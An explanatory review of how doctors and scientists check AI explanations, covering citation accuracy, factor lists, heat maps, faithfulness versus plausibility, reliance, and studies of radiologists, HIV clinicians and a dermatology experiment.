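# How experts check AI explanations in science and medicine

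## What AI explanations contain and what can be checked

Scientists and clinicians increasingly use AI systems that support their answers with material such as colours laid over an X-ray, a ranking of the patient's risk factors, a few sentences of reasoning, or a list of references. Any such support counts as an *explanation*. Its reader is usually a domain expert, a person trained in the subject (such as radiology or chemistry) who may not know how the AI works. *Verification* means finding out whether one particular answer is correct. This differs from judging whether the system is good in general, because even when a system is right 95 times in 100, the user still has to work out whether the current case is one of the five it gets wrong.

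Checking AI explanations matters more in late 2026 than it did a few years ago, because AI systems now produce expert-level work in many fields faster than experts can read it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports that specialised clinical tools and general language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) score between 88% and 96% on exam-style medical questions, too close together for the tests to separate them. People are still answerable for the results, such as the physician who signs a prescription or the author who signs a paper.

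### One recommendation, taken apart

In an invented case, a physician is treating an 84-year-old woman who has moderate kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. She takes warfarin, an old blood thinner, and the physician asks an AI system whether to change the treatment. The output is a recommendation to switch to a newer blood thinner at the standard dose, with a confidence score of 91%. It includes three reasons: her age puts her at high risk of stroke, the newer drug caused fewer major bleeds than warfarin in a large trial, and her kidneys work well enough for the standard dose. It also includes citations to the trial and to a study of dosing in kidney disease.

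Nobody can check the answer itself when the decision is made. The answer is correct if the woman will do better on the new drug than she would have done on the old one, but only one of those outcomes can be observed. The physician has to rely on substitutes such as a guideline, a colleague or her own judgement, whereas a chemist can often run the reaction. A single patient's outcome can't confirm or refute the confidence score either, because a score of 91% means that about 91 in 100 such recommendations should turn out right.

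The factual claims are easier to check. The patient's age and latest kidney result are in her chart. The claim about bleeding has to be checked against the trial report, and finding the number there isn't enough, because it may describe something else. *Beyond fabrication*, a 2026 study of papers written by AI research agents, examined 53 numbers that lacked proper support and found that 47 were real values from the agent's own files, attached to the wrong experiment, run or statistic. In the physician's case, the equivalent error would be a bleeding rate that the trial report gives for a lower dose.

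When an explanation cites a source, experts can also check whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. Jeong checked both for AI agents (language models that can search databases on their own) working on open biomedical questions. Of 4,863 citations, 0.7% did not lead to a real paper. About 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim, according to an AI judge, or 10.6% according to a judge from another model family. Jeong left the comparison with human medical experts to later work. In one case, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model's text named the right trial, so the only error was the identifier.

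Language models still invent references. The neurocritical care study *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that more than one in four references matched no real publication, though many of these had plausible authors, journals and page numbers.

A real source can fail a claim in several ways. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) sorts them into five, which look like this when applied to the physician's bleeding claim:

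| Verdict | What the physician would find on opening the trial |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | A study of cataract surgery |
| Peripheral | A study of the newer drug that never discusses bleeding |
| Misreported | 20% fewer major bleeds, where the AI output has 40% |
| Contradicted | More major bleeds on the newer drug |
| Partially supported | Fewer major bleeds in patients under 75, where the AI output has no age limit |

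Under the scheme, partial support is a minor error and every other error is major, which is sensible for auditing text. But the missing age limit, which counts as minor, could be the most dangerous error in the table for a woman of 84.

Even if both citations are accurate, the conclusion may not follow from them. The trial shows fewer bleeds among its participants, and the dosing study shows that the standard dose produces acceptable drug levels in people with moderate kidney disease. Neither shows that people with kidney disease bleed less on the newer drug than on warfarin, which the recommendation depends on. If the dosing study reanalysed patients from the same trial, the two sources may not be independent evidence either. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, make the general point that corroboration requires independent evidence, and that restating the same thing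 in other words does not count.

The last thing to check is whether the prescription fits the patient. If she weighs 43 kilograms, or takes an antifungal drug that slows the clearance of the new one, and nobody entered this into the system, every sentence on the screen could be true and the prescription still wrong. Peng and Feng treat fit to the user's situation as a separate question from whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. They observe that citations, as usually displayed, show only whether a source exists, and sometimes do so unreliably. They also suggest that where checking is laborious, a visible citation may work as a "stopping cue", a signal that no further checking is necessary. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so this is a hypothesis, though a plausible one.

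People make all of these errors too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, cites a recalculation across 15 earlier studies that put the rate of quotation errors in the literature at 14.5%, with most of the errors major. The scale is new, because one AI-assisted paper can cite another and repeat a false reference without anyone having opened it.

### The kinds of explanation

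The physician received written reasons and citations. Other systems would have given her something else, and each form leaves a different gap.

*Factor lists* give each input a score for its contribution to the output. The scores are often computed with SHAP, a method based on the game-theory problem of dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose a model puts a patient's yearly risk of stroke at 2% with no information about her, 5% with her age alone, 4% with her kidney disease alone and 9% with both. Age adds 3 percentage points if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 4. Kidney disease adds 2 or 4, so its share is 3. Together the shares make up the whole rise from 2% to 9%. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023) note in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the main concern about SHAP is that it treats factors as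 independent and ignores causal relations. Kidney function declines with age, so a physician can learn little from the split between 4 and 3 about what is endangering the patient.

Besides a factor list, an explanation can be a *counterfactual*, which shows what change in the input would have changed the output, or a *rule*, which states conditions sufficient for the output. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, generated all three for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. In their counterfactual example, the patient would have dropped out of the top 5% of risk with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and *less* supplied oxygen. No clinician would reduce the oxygen to make the patient safer. Sicker patients get more of it, so the model has learned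 to treat it as a sign of illness. The counterfactual describes the model, but a hurried reader could mistake it for advice about treatment.

*Heat maps* colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, call them the prototypical clinical explanation. They can expose gross errors. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* describes how colour on a tissue fold or scanner artefact gives a pathologist reason to suspect that the model has learned the wrong thing. Colour on the tumour is weaker evidence than it looks, because the map doesn't show whether the model responded to the shape of the cells or the darkness of the stain. Fayaz, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the map from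 the clinician's interpretation of it, and much of what the map seems to show comes from the clinician. After a study of chest X-rays, researchers quoted in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* judged such maps not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

Some systems retrieve *similar cases*, such as earlier patients with comparable scans and known outcomes. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review of research on health professionals, lists similar cases among the things they want to see about an individual decision, along with the important factors and the certainty of the output. But two scans may resemble each other because the patients have the same disease or because the hospitals use the same scanner, and the display may not show which.

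*Written reasons* are the most flexible form of explanation and the hardest to check, since the text can include things that were nowhere in the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that predict first and then explain the prediction from systems that generate the reasoning first. An explanation generated after the prediction cannot have produced the answer. When the reasoning comes first, as in *chain-of-thought*, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, the text can influence the answer but may still omit the deciding factor.

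*Citations*, unlike all of these, point to evidence outside the model. Peng and Feng distinguish explainability, which concerns how or why an output came about, from traceability, which is the possibility of following a claim back to its evidence. The physician's link to the trial may settle whether the newer drug causes fewer bleeds, but it doesn't show why the system recommended the drug. Even a perfect factor list would describe only the model, so she still wouldn't know whether the model is right about blood thinners.

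### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the person reading it, and *faithful* if it accurately describes what produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give an invented example in which a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and attributes the prediction to white blood cell count and serotonin level. A physician accepts this explanation because it makes medical sense, but the prediction actually depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit. A faithful explanation can also be unhelpful. A model asked for 5! (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) might retrieve 120 from memory, and a faithful explanation would have to report that, which would not help a student learn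 how factorials work.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this at all, because anyone who understood how the model works would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test the model instead, for example by deleting the words that a heat map marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. These tests are still indirect, and Sun describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

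An explanation can help people make good decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a hypothetical heat map over text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the map would never correctly show how the model reached its answer. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is therefore a third property and needs its own test. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, since a faithful explanation may accurately describe bad reasoning.

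### Trust, reliance and better decisions

*Trust* is a person's belief that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output, which can be observed in what people accept or change. A physician on a night shift may doubt the system but follow it because there is no pharmacist to ask. Another physician may rate the system highly but keep a patient on warfarin against its advice, because the drug has suited the patient for ten years.

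In the study by Brown and colleagues, 39 nurses and physicians reported more trust in the model after seeing explanations, with the largest increase after factor lists. But the model rated all five patients in the study as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that all five looked high-risk. Because none of the predictions was mistaken, the study could not test whether an explanation would lower trust in a wrong one.

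*Appropriate reliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can fail at this by rejecting good advice or through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. For example, a physician might see that her patient's kidney function has dropped since last month but still prescribe the standard dose the AI suggested. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who shared an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them tested novices, so most of what researchers know about it comes from people who were not experts in the task.

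The most demanding standard is *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Suppose, in a hypothetical group of 100 patients, that a physician alone would choose correctly for 80 and the system for 90. Both are right about 74 patients, only the physician about 6, only the system about 16, and neither about 4. The 74 shared successes don't show whether she can tell good advice from bad, which is why Raees and Papangelis favour measures based on cases where the person and the AI disagree. Say she switches to the system's answer for 12 of the 16 patients where only it is right, and keeps her own answer for 3 of the 6 where only she is right. She ends with 89 correct decisions, one fewer than if she had accepted every recommendation.

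## What scientists and clinicians do when they check an AI's output

The physician's 89 correct decisions out of 100 don't show how she made them. They don't show which recommendations made her hesitate, what she opened first, or why she decided she had seen enough. Researchers have tried to learn this by watching experts work and interviewing them. Interviews are the weaker method here because they record what people say they do. Someone who says she always opens the original paper may sometimes skip it.

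Together, the studies suggest a usual sequence, though the evidence is better for some steps than for others. First, something in the output clashes with the expert's own view, or at least with her expectation. She then looks at whatever she can read quickly, such as a lab value or an abstract. If that doesn't settle the matter, she goes to the underlying images or data, if she has them and has time. She stops when she can explain the output or when looking again turns up nothing new. If her answer still differs from the system's, she usually keeps her own.

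### What sets off a check

The clearest trigger for checking an AI's explanation is disagreement with its output. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 people who work in HIV care in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that predicts *viral failure*, in which treatment no longer keeps the virus under control. The participants, who included physicians, nurses, pharmacists and social workers, talked through three invented patients while looking at the screens, and then gave interviews. One clinician said they might open the explanation if the tool rated a patient as high risk and they thought the risk was lower, but probably wouldn't bother if the two matched.

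Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern, but they quote only that clinician to support it. The risk levels on the screens were also illustrative, not computed by a model for those patients, and nobody had to decide whether to click while a real patient waited.

An earlier study of older systems provides better evidence. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours there over ten months and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. The AI tools marked places on an image or produced a number, without explanation, and the radiologists looked at the result after forming their own opinion. When a tool agreed with them, they finished the report quickly. One lung radiologist said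 that a scan on which the tool had found nothing put a big smile on his face. But in all three departments, the tool and the radiologist disagreed in most of the cases the researchers saw, so radiologists faced disagreements many times a day.

If experts check an AI's output when they disagree with it, they will look least closely where they and the AI make the same mistake. This fits the earlier finding that people who agree with an AI's conclusion examine its reasoning less.

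Scientists often have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, as when a researcher asks what is known about an unfamiliar protein. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, think aloud while exploring the literature with AI tools in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Seven raised the problem that the output sounded equally sure whether or not a clear answer existed. It therefore lacked a cue that people rely on with each other, because a colleague's hesitation over a point shows the listener what to check.

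Some scientists routinely check AI output. Several of the 17 people interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) described comparing AI answers with the original publications instead of accepting summaries. The interviewees worked across the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2, a research institute that builds AI tools for science, found them through its own earlier survey work, so they may have thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues.

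The first check on AI-written code can be automatic. European XFEL, a research centre near Hamburg that produces intense X-ray pulses, gives visiting scientists more data than many of them know how to analyse. *From Overload to Insights* (Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype assistant meant to write analysis code for them. When the team demonstrated it to 12 of the centre's data specialists in March 2026, some of the code failed to run because it called functions from the centre's own software library incorrectly. Noticing this took no expertise, but it is much harder to catch code that runs and does the wrong analysis.

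### What they look at first

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, studied errors of this harder kind. They gave 22 professionals at a large software company a set of ten answers, eight of which contained an error. The answers came from Code Interpreter, a 2023 OpenAI system that wrote and ran code on a user's data. One question was how many items bought in November had been returned to the seller. The person asking wanted the number of different products, but the AI counted units. In the paper's worked example, the right answer is 2, but the AI gave 5, with working code and a fluent explanation.

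The analysts usually began by reading the AI's description of its steps, and sometimes the code, to find out what it had done. Once something looked wrong, they turned to the data and checked whether the numbers made sense. One analyst, working on a question about flights, spotted a problem from the written explanation alone and only then opened the tables. Analysts also used the two together, for example by glancing at the table a step produced to confirm what the step did.

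Starting with the procedure is reasonable when the data are unfamiliar, but it can miss errors that are visible only in the data. In another task, the AI had to list the top-rated Nivea products and missed the ones sold as "Nivea Men". A step that selects Nivea products looks correct, so an analyst who checks the product data only when the explanation looks suspicious may never discover the second name.

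The study probably shows people at their most careful. The practice task contained a deliberate mistake, the researchers then asked directly whether each answer was right, and the analysts could take as long as they liked within the session. The analysts also couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions, which many people would now do first.

The HIV clinicians instead began with the patient's data. They looked for the viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, because they already use these numbers. An experienced clinician can read them in seconds, estimate the risk herself, and then judge the AI's estimate against her own.

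Some of their next questions were about the record itself. The mock-up numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them, so one clinician couldn't tell when the results were from. Another saw an entry for injection drug use in 2022 and wanted to know when someone had recorded it. The clinicians also asked about circumstances they thought a model might miss, such as homelessness, lapsed insurance or a family that had disowned the patient. The screens included a factor list, but it couldn't show how old an entry was or whether the patient had lost his flat.

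Researchers reading the literature also take a shortcut by judging sources on their reputation. All 15 of Gautam and Choi's participants did this, preferring authors whose work they knew and otherwise going by such things as citation counts and the journal. Researchers can learn something about a paper this way in a few seconds, but not whether the AI has reported it correctly.

Eight of them also checked by hand, sometimes going over the same names, dates and citations more than once. One read the abstract first to make sure the tool hadn't invented things or taken them out of context, which had happened to her before. Checking the abstract is enough to catch an invented or irrelevant paper, but it will often miss the more common error described earlier, a real number attached to the wrong experiment, because the number may appear only in a table in the full paper.

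Scientists can't tell which papers an AI left out by opening the ones it cited. Ai2's interviewees worried about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis, and one of Gautam and Choi's participants complained that he couldn't see how a tool chose which papers to add. The tool may have filtered out a missing study as irrelevant, or the study may never have been in the database. To find out, the scientist has to run her own search, which is much of the work she was trying to avoid. Ai2 suggests testing AI systems on whether they overlook contradictory evidence, so that each user doesn't have to check for it, but this is still a proposal.

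Experts have more to check when they use AI agents. Ai2 notes that a researcher may need to know whether an agent followed the requested method and which files it opened. It groups the scientists' comments into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. These cover more than whether a system performs well. A correct analysis can still be unusable if the agent read confidential patient files to produce it, and checking the result would not reveal that.

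### Why only some radiologists looked closely

The three departments that Lebovitz and colleagues observed are useful to compare because they were alike in many ways. They belonged to the same hospital and had similar attitudes to AI. Their tools all had good published results, and none gave reasons for its results. Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in much the same way. But only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's result.

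| Department | Other evidence to hand | Time | What the tool produced | Usual response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | CT scans in thin slices with adjustable contrast, and earlier scans | Strong pressure to work quickly | Circles around suspected nodules | Examined the marked area again and often revised the diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms, earlier images, sometimes ultrasound | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each on average | Shapes around suspected cancers | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark |
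| Bone age in children | One X-ray of the hand and a book of reference images | Seven or eight of these cases a day, among 40 to 50 others | An age in years and months | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed the answer |

When the lung tool marked something unexpected, the radiologist zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist checked each of three marks on areas he had not flagged, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. These doctors knew that nodules could be hidden behind a rib, and the tool sometimes found one they had missed. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician before reluctantly writing her report without it.

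The bone-age radiologists had much less to work with. One of them estimated a boy's skeletal age at between 8 and 9, and the tool's answer was close to 10. To find out why, she looked at the X-ray and the book again, but she found nothing new and kept her estimate. The reference images are one year apart, so she could not reproduce an answer such as 11 years and 8 months.

The lung radiologists could check their tool's output without knowing how it worked, because it circled each suspected nodule on the scan and they could look there themselves. The bone-age tool gave an estimate, such as nearly 10, with no location to check. One radiologist said that she and her colleagues might disagree with the tool if it was relying on the wrist bones, but she couldn't tell whether it was. The algorithm's developers could produce heat maps of the regions that mattered most, but the hospital had not installed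 that feature. Although heat maps have the weaknesses described earlier, even a rough one might have helped her find out.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things encourage experts to look more closely: a tool that reduces their uncertainty, enough time, and rich evidence from other sources. This is plausible, but a study of three departments in one hospital can't show which matters most. The study also doesn't show that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses, because the researchers had no long-term outcomes for the patients. The breast radiologists complained that their tool marked old scars and harmless calcium deposits. If most of its marks were like that, it may have been reasonable to only glance at them.

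Quickly dismissing the tool's output may also have had drawbacks. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back for more imaging because of an area the tool had not marked. A colleague read the new images and judged the area benign. Giving the tool more weight might have spared the patient the extra visit, but it might also have led the radiologist to miss a cancer in someone else.

### When a check ends

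The most satisfying end to a check is an explanation of why the expert and the AI disagree. A lung radiologist overruled the tool on two places it had marked because he recognised them as normal parts of the bone that can resemble nodules. Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists who could explain their disagreement in this way felt more confident in the final report. The bone-age radiologist also overruled the AI, but she could say only that its estimate seemed too high.

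Literature checks have no clear stopping point. A scientist can confirm that a paper exists, then that the abstract fits, then that the figure is right, and still wonder what is missing. This may partly explain the repeated checking that Gautam and Choi observed.

Some of the HIV clinicians cared most about knowing what to do next. One said that a risk score added little because they already knew as much from the viral load. The same clinician imagined a 67% risk of failure broken down into 20 points for drug use, 15 for missed medication and 15 for homelessness, so that a social worker could try to find the patient housing. Another had no interest in the weights. The first clinician's request is understandable, but a factor list describes only the model. A clinician who assumed that housing the patient would lower the risk by 15 points would have stopped checking too early.

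### Time, evidence and second chances

A breast radiologist with three minutes for each patient can't check an AI's output the way a researcher writing a literature review can. The researcher can usually return to a doubtful citation the next day, open the paper, ask for the data or rerun the code. A clinician can consult the patient's history and earlier scans, often see the patient in person, and order another test, but she can't treat the same patient twice and compare the results.

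Much of science is closer to the clinician's position than this contrast suggests. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do physical work in laboratories and in the field, most of them at their workplaces. One neuroscientist studies rats that take six months to train. He spends another three months building the device he implants in a rat's brain, in surgery that lasts at least eight hours. If he followed a wrong answer from an AI during the operation and the rat died, he would lose all that work. He weighs the time AI might save against the time he would lose to an error, and he doesn't think using it for surgery is worth the risk.

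Scientists preparing nuclear fusion experiments depend on scarce time at large shared lasers, and a failed trial is hard to repeat. One said people were far more comfortable trusting another person to check the data because so much rested on it. Checking on the spot can also be impossible. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks to prevent contamination, so its scientists write their notes outside before they put on their suits.

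The same group readily used AI when mistakes would do little harm. A psychology student who was about to cancel a day of experiments because of a faulty graphics card asked ChatGPT for possible causes and workarounds. A primate researcher asked which blade to use for cutting acrylic sheet. Both could test an answer within minutes by trying it, and a wrong one would waste little more than a cable or a piece of plastic.

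The interviewees also talked about *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people struggle to put into words. The primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight, which he attributes to intuition. A fusion scientist said that there isn't always a clear right or wrong in judging whether a measurement is good enough to keep. Experts like these may correctly reject an AI's output without being able to cite evidence, which makes their checks hard for others to review. Most of the participants took "AI" to mean chatbots, and they described their work to the researchers instead of performing it. Their view that AI can't match such skills is therefore an untested opinion about the tools they knew.

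People learn these skills by doing the work. Many of the doctoral students in Gautam and Choi's study had learned to do research before AI tools were common. One participant judged a set of plots by comparing the number of data points and the error bars with those from her own past projects. A student without past projects couldn't make that comparison. A professor in the study worried that students wouldn't be able to tell when information applied. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach one day.

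### When the conflict remains

Radiologists who still disagreed with the AI mostly went with their own judgement, since they were responsible for the diagnosis. In breast cancer, they gave especially little weight to a normal result from the tool. One radiologist explained that if an area looked worrying, you couldn't skip a biopsy just because the software had found it normal. This rule is defensible when a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, but it means the AI can hardly ever correct an expert who is too cautious.

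One of the HIV clinicians distrusted AI but wanted to run the system alongside normal practice for a while to see whether it helped before deciding. That would be a better basis for judgement than any single disagreement, but it would take many patients, and the clinician would need to record whether the system or the clinician turned out to be right.

Unlike the radiologists, scientists can stop asking the AI that kind of question. Ten of Gautam and Choi's 15 participants used it only for low-stakes tasks, such as getting an overview of a field, and did the central work themselves. One researcher had stopped using AI tools after getting too many confident answers that had little to do with his questions.

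Other users take the problem to someone else. At European XFEL, the AI assistant was supposed to help the data specialists by answering routine questions, including at night when nobody was on duty. The specialists pointed out that it could also add to their work if visiting scientists started bringing them AI-written code that didn't work.

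## Comparing the AI's answer with one's own judgement

An expert who checks further only when the AI disagrees with her is using it as a second opinion. The value of that opinion depends on how often each of them is right and how often they make the same mistake.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose an expert and an AI each answer a question with two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous. The AI is right in 80% of cases and the expert in 70%, and their errors are *independent*, meaning that the expert is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. Both are then right in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Because there are only two possible answers, they also agree whenever both are wrong, so they agree in 62% of cases. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time (56/62).

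They disagree on the other 38. The AI is right in 24 of them (0.8 × 0.3) and the expert in 14 (0.2 × 0.7), so the AI is right in about 63% of their disagreements.

Agreement therefore gives her a fairly good reason to move on, but disagreement is harder to use. The AI is more likely to be right, but if she always deferred to it, she would only match its 80%, and her own opinion would add nothing. To do better, she has to keep some of her 14 right answers without losing too many of the AI's 24.

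Her own certainty can help. Suppose she feels sure about half of her cases and gets 90% of those right, but only 50% of the rest. Her average is still 70%. When she is sure and the AI disagrees, she is right about 69% of the time. When she is unsure and the AI disagrees, the AI is right 80% of the time. If she keeps the answers she is sure of and takes the AI's answer otherwise, she gets 85% right, which is better than either alone. This depends on her being more accurate when she feels sure. It also assumes that the AI does as well on the cases she finds hard as on the others, which may not be true.

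The expert's errors and the AI's are usually not independent. Both can misread a blurred photograph, and an AI trained on physicians' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes. In the table, the two accuracies stay at 80% and 70%, and only the number of shared errors changes.

| Cases in 100 where both are wrong | Cases where they agree | Answer is right when they agree | AI is right when they disagree |
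|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (independent errors) | 62 | 90% | 63% |
| 14 | 78 | 82% | 73% |
| 20 (the expert repeats every AI error) | 90 | 78% | 100% |

In the bottom row, agreement makes the AI's answer slightly less likely to be right. Matching answers are right 78% of the time, compared with 80% for all the AI's answers. An expert might find 90% agreement with the AI reassuring, but with these accuracies it can happen only if she makes every mistake the AI makes.

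Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because two wrong answers can differ. If there are ten possible diagnoses, errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine, matching answers would be right almost 99% of the time. In practice, wrong answers tend to be diseases that look like the right one, so the true figure would be lower.

### An experiment with skin photographs

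*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how people use an AI's answer when they also have their own. The participants were 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

After a short tutorial, each lay person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs. The physicians and students had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without patient history. Most of these photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a skin lymphoma or pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself).

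The AI was right in about 79% of the cases the physicians saw, but only because the researchers had selected the images to produce that accuracy. On a wider set of test images, the model's average accuracy across the four main diseases was 48%. The physicians therefore saw more accurate answers than the model would have given in a clinic.

Each participant saw one of four displays: the prediction with a confidence score, a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the reasons. The researchers gave it the photograph and a separate model's diagnosis and told it to explain the diagnosis, even when it was wrong. The text therefore couldn't describe how the other model had reached its diagnosis.

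All four displays helped the lay people on average, raising their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons did best overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the same effects held for a weaker AI, written reasons would do more harm than good once its accuracy fell below about 61%, compared with about 63% for the bare prediction. Written reasons increased both the gains when the AI was right and the losses when it was wrong, without much changing the ratio between them.

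The overall figures also don't show which mistakes the AI prevented. Accuracy rose by 11 points on harmless moles and hardly changed on melanomas, so the AI spared people some false alarms but did not help them find more cancers.

In the table, written reasons look worse than a bare prediction when the AI is wrong, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). There is stronger evidence that written reasons widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice (p = 0.035), as one would expect if people followed the AI more closely.

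GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often, it cited real ones that were faint or ambiguous in the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the written reasons included a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a warning sign that the tutorial had taught people to look for, but they had no way of knowing that some harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

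The main figures are the same in the preprint and the journal version. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a Digital Health Insights trade report on the published paper, also gives a gain of 13.4 points and losses of 21.1 and 14.6 points. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu rounds the effects of written reasons to 13% and 21%. The figures below on physicians' unaided accuracy, students and the order of answers come from the preprint.

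### Did expertise protect the physicians?

When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of the physicians' first-choice diagnosis changed by about two points at most, whichever display they saw. Xu's explanation is that experts can test the AI's reasons against what they already know, whereas beginners may treat the reasons as part of the evidence. This is plausible and fits what clinicians say about how they work, but the experiment is a weak test of it.

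Without the AI, the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The lay people's accuracy fell by up to 21 percentage points from about 70%, a loss of roughly three in ten of their right answers. The same proportional loss would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by about 3.5 points. Each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions, so a drop of that size would have been hard to detect within any one display group.

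Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the cases in which a physician might have followed the AI's wrong advice. Suppose she looks at a Lyme rash and writes "eczema", then sees the AI's wrong suggestion of psoriasis and switches to that. Both answers are wrong, so her score doesn't change even though she followed bad advice. The lay people had only two answers to choose from, so anyone who switched to the wrong answer gave up the right one and lowered the score. A fairer test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

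Comparing the physicians with the medical students partly addresses this problem, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

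This measure does not distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and gets each case right 11.5% of the time. If the AI is wrong about two cases, she will get both wrong 78% of the time, so she will usually count as deferential even though she never deferred. A lay person who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would miss both only 9% of the time. If the students knew less than the physicians, more of them would have counted as deferential even if they were no more inclined to follow the AI.

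The same problem affects the study's conclusion that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. The deferential lay people started with lower accuracy than the others (65.8% against 72.5%), but the definition of "deferential" would produce a difference in this direction even if nobody paid attention to the AI.

Columbia DBMI's article also states that resistance to bad advice "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The preprint doesn't show a steady pattern. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but there was no clear difference between those with more than 20 years and the one-to-three-year group.

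General reasoning ability may also have mattered. The participants answered three short puzzles, including one that asks how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if 10 printers print 10 pages in 10 seconds. (The answer is 10 seconds.) The deferential share was 4.4 points lower for each puzzle solved, so the difference between solving all three and solving none was about twice the difference between physicians and students.

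Medical knowledge probably did help, since someone who can't recognise Lyme disease has very little chance of being right when the AI is wrong. But the study doesn't show that physicians are good at noticing bad advice about diseases they don't recognise, which is when they would most want help.

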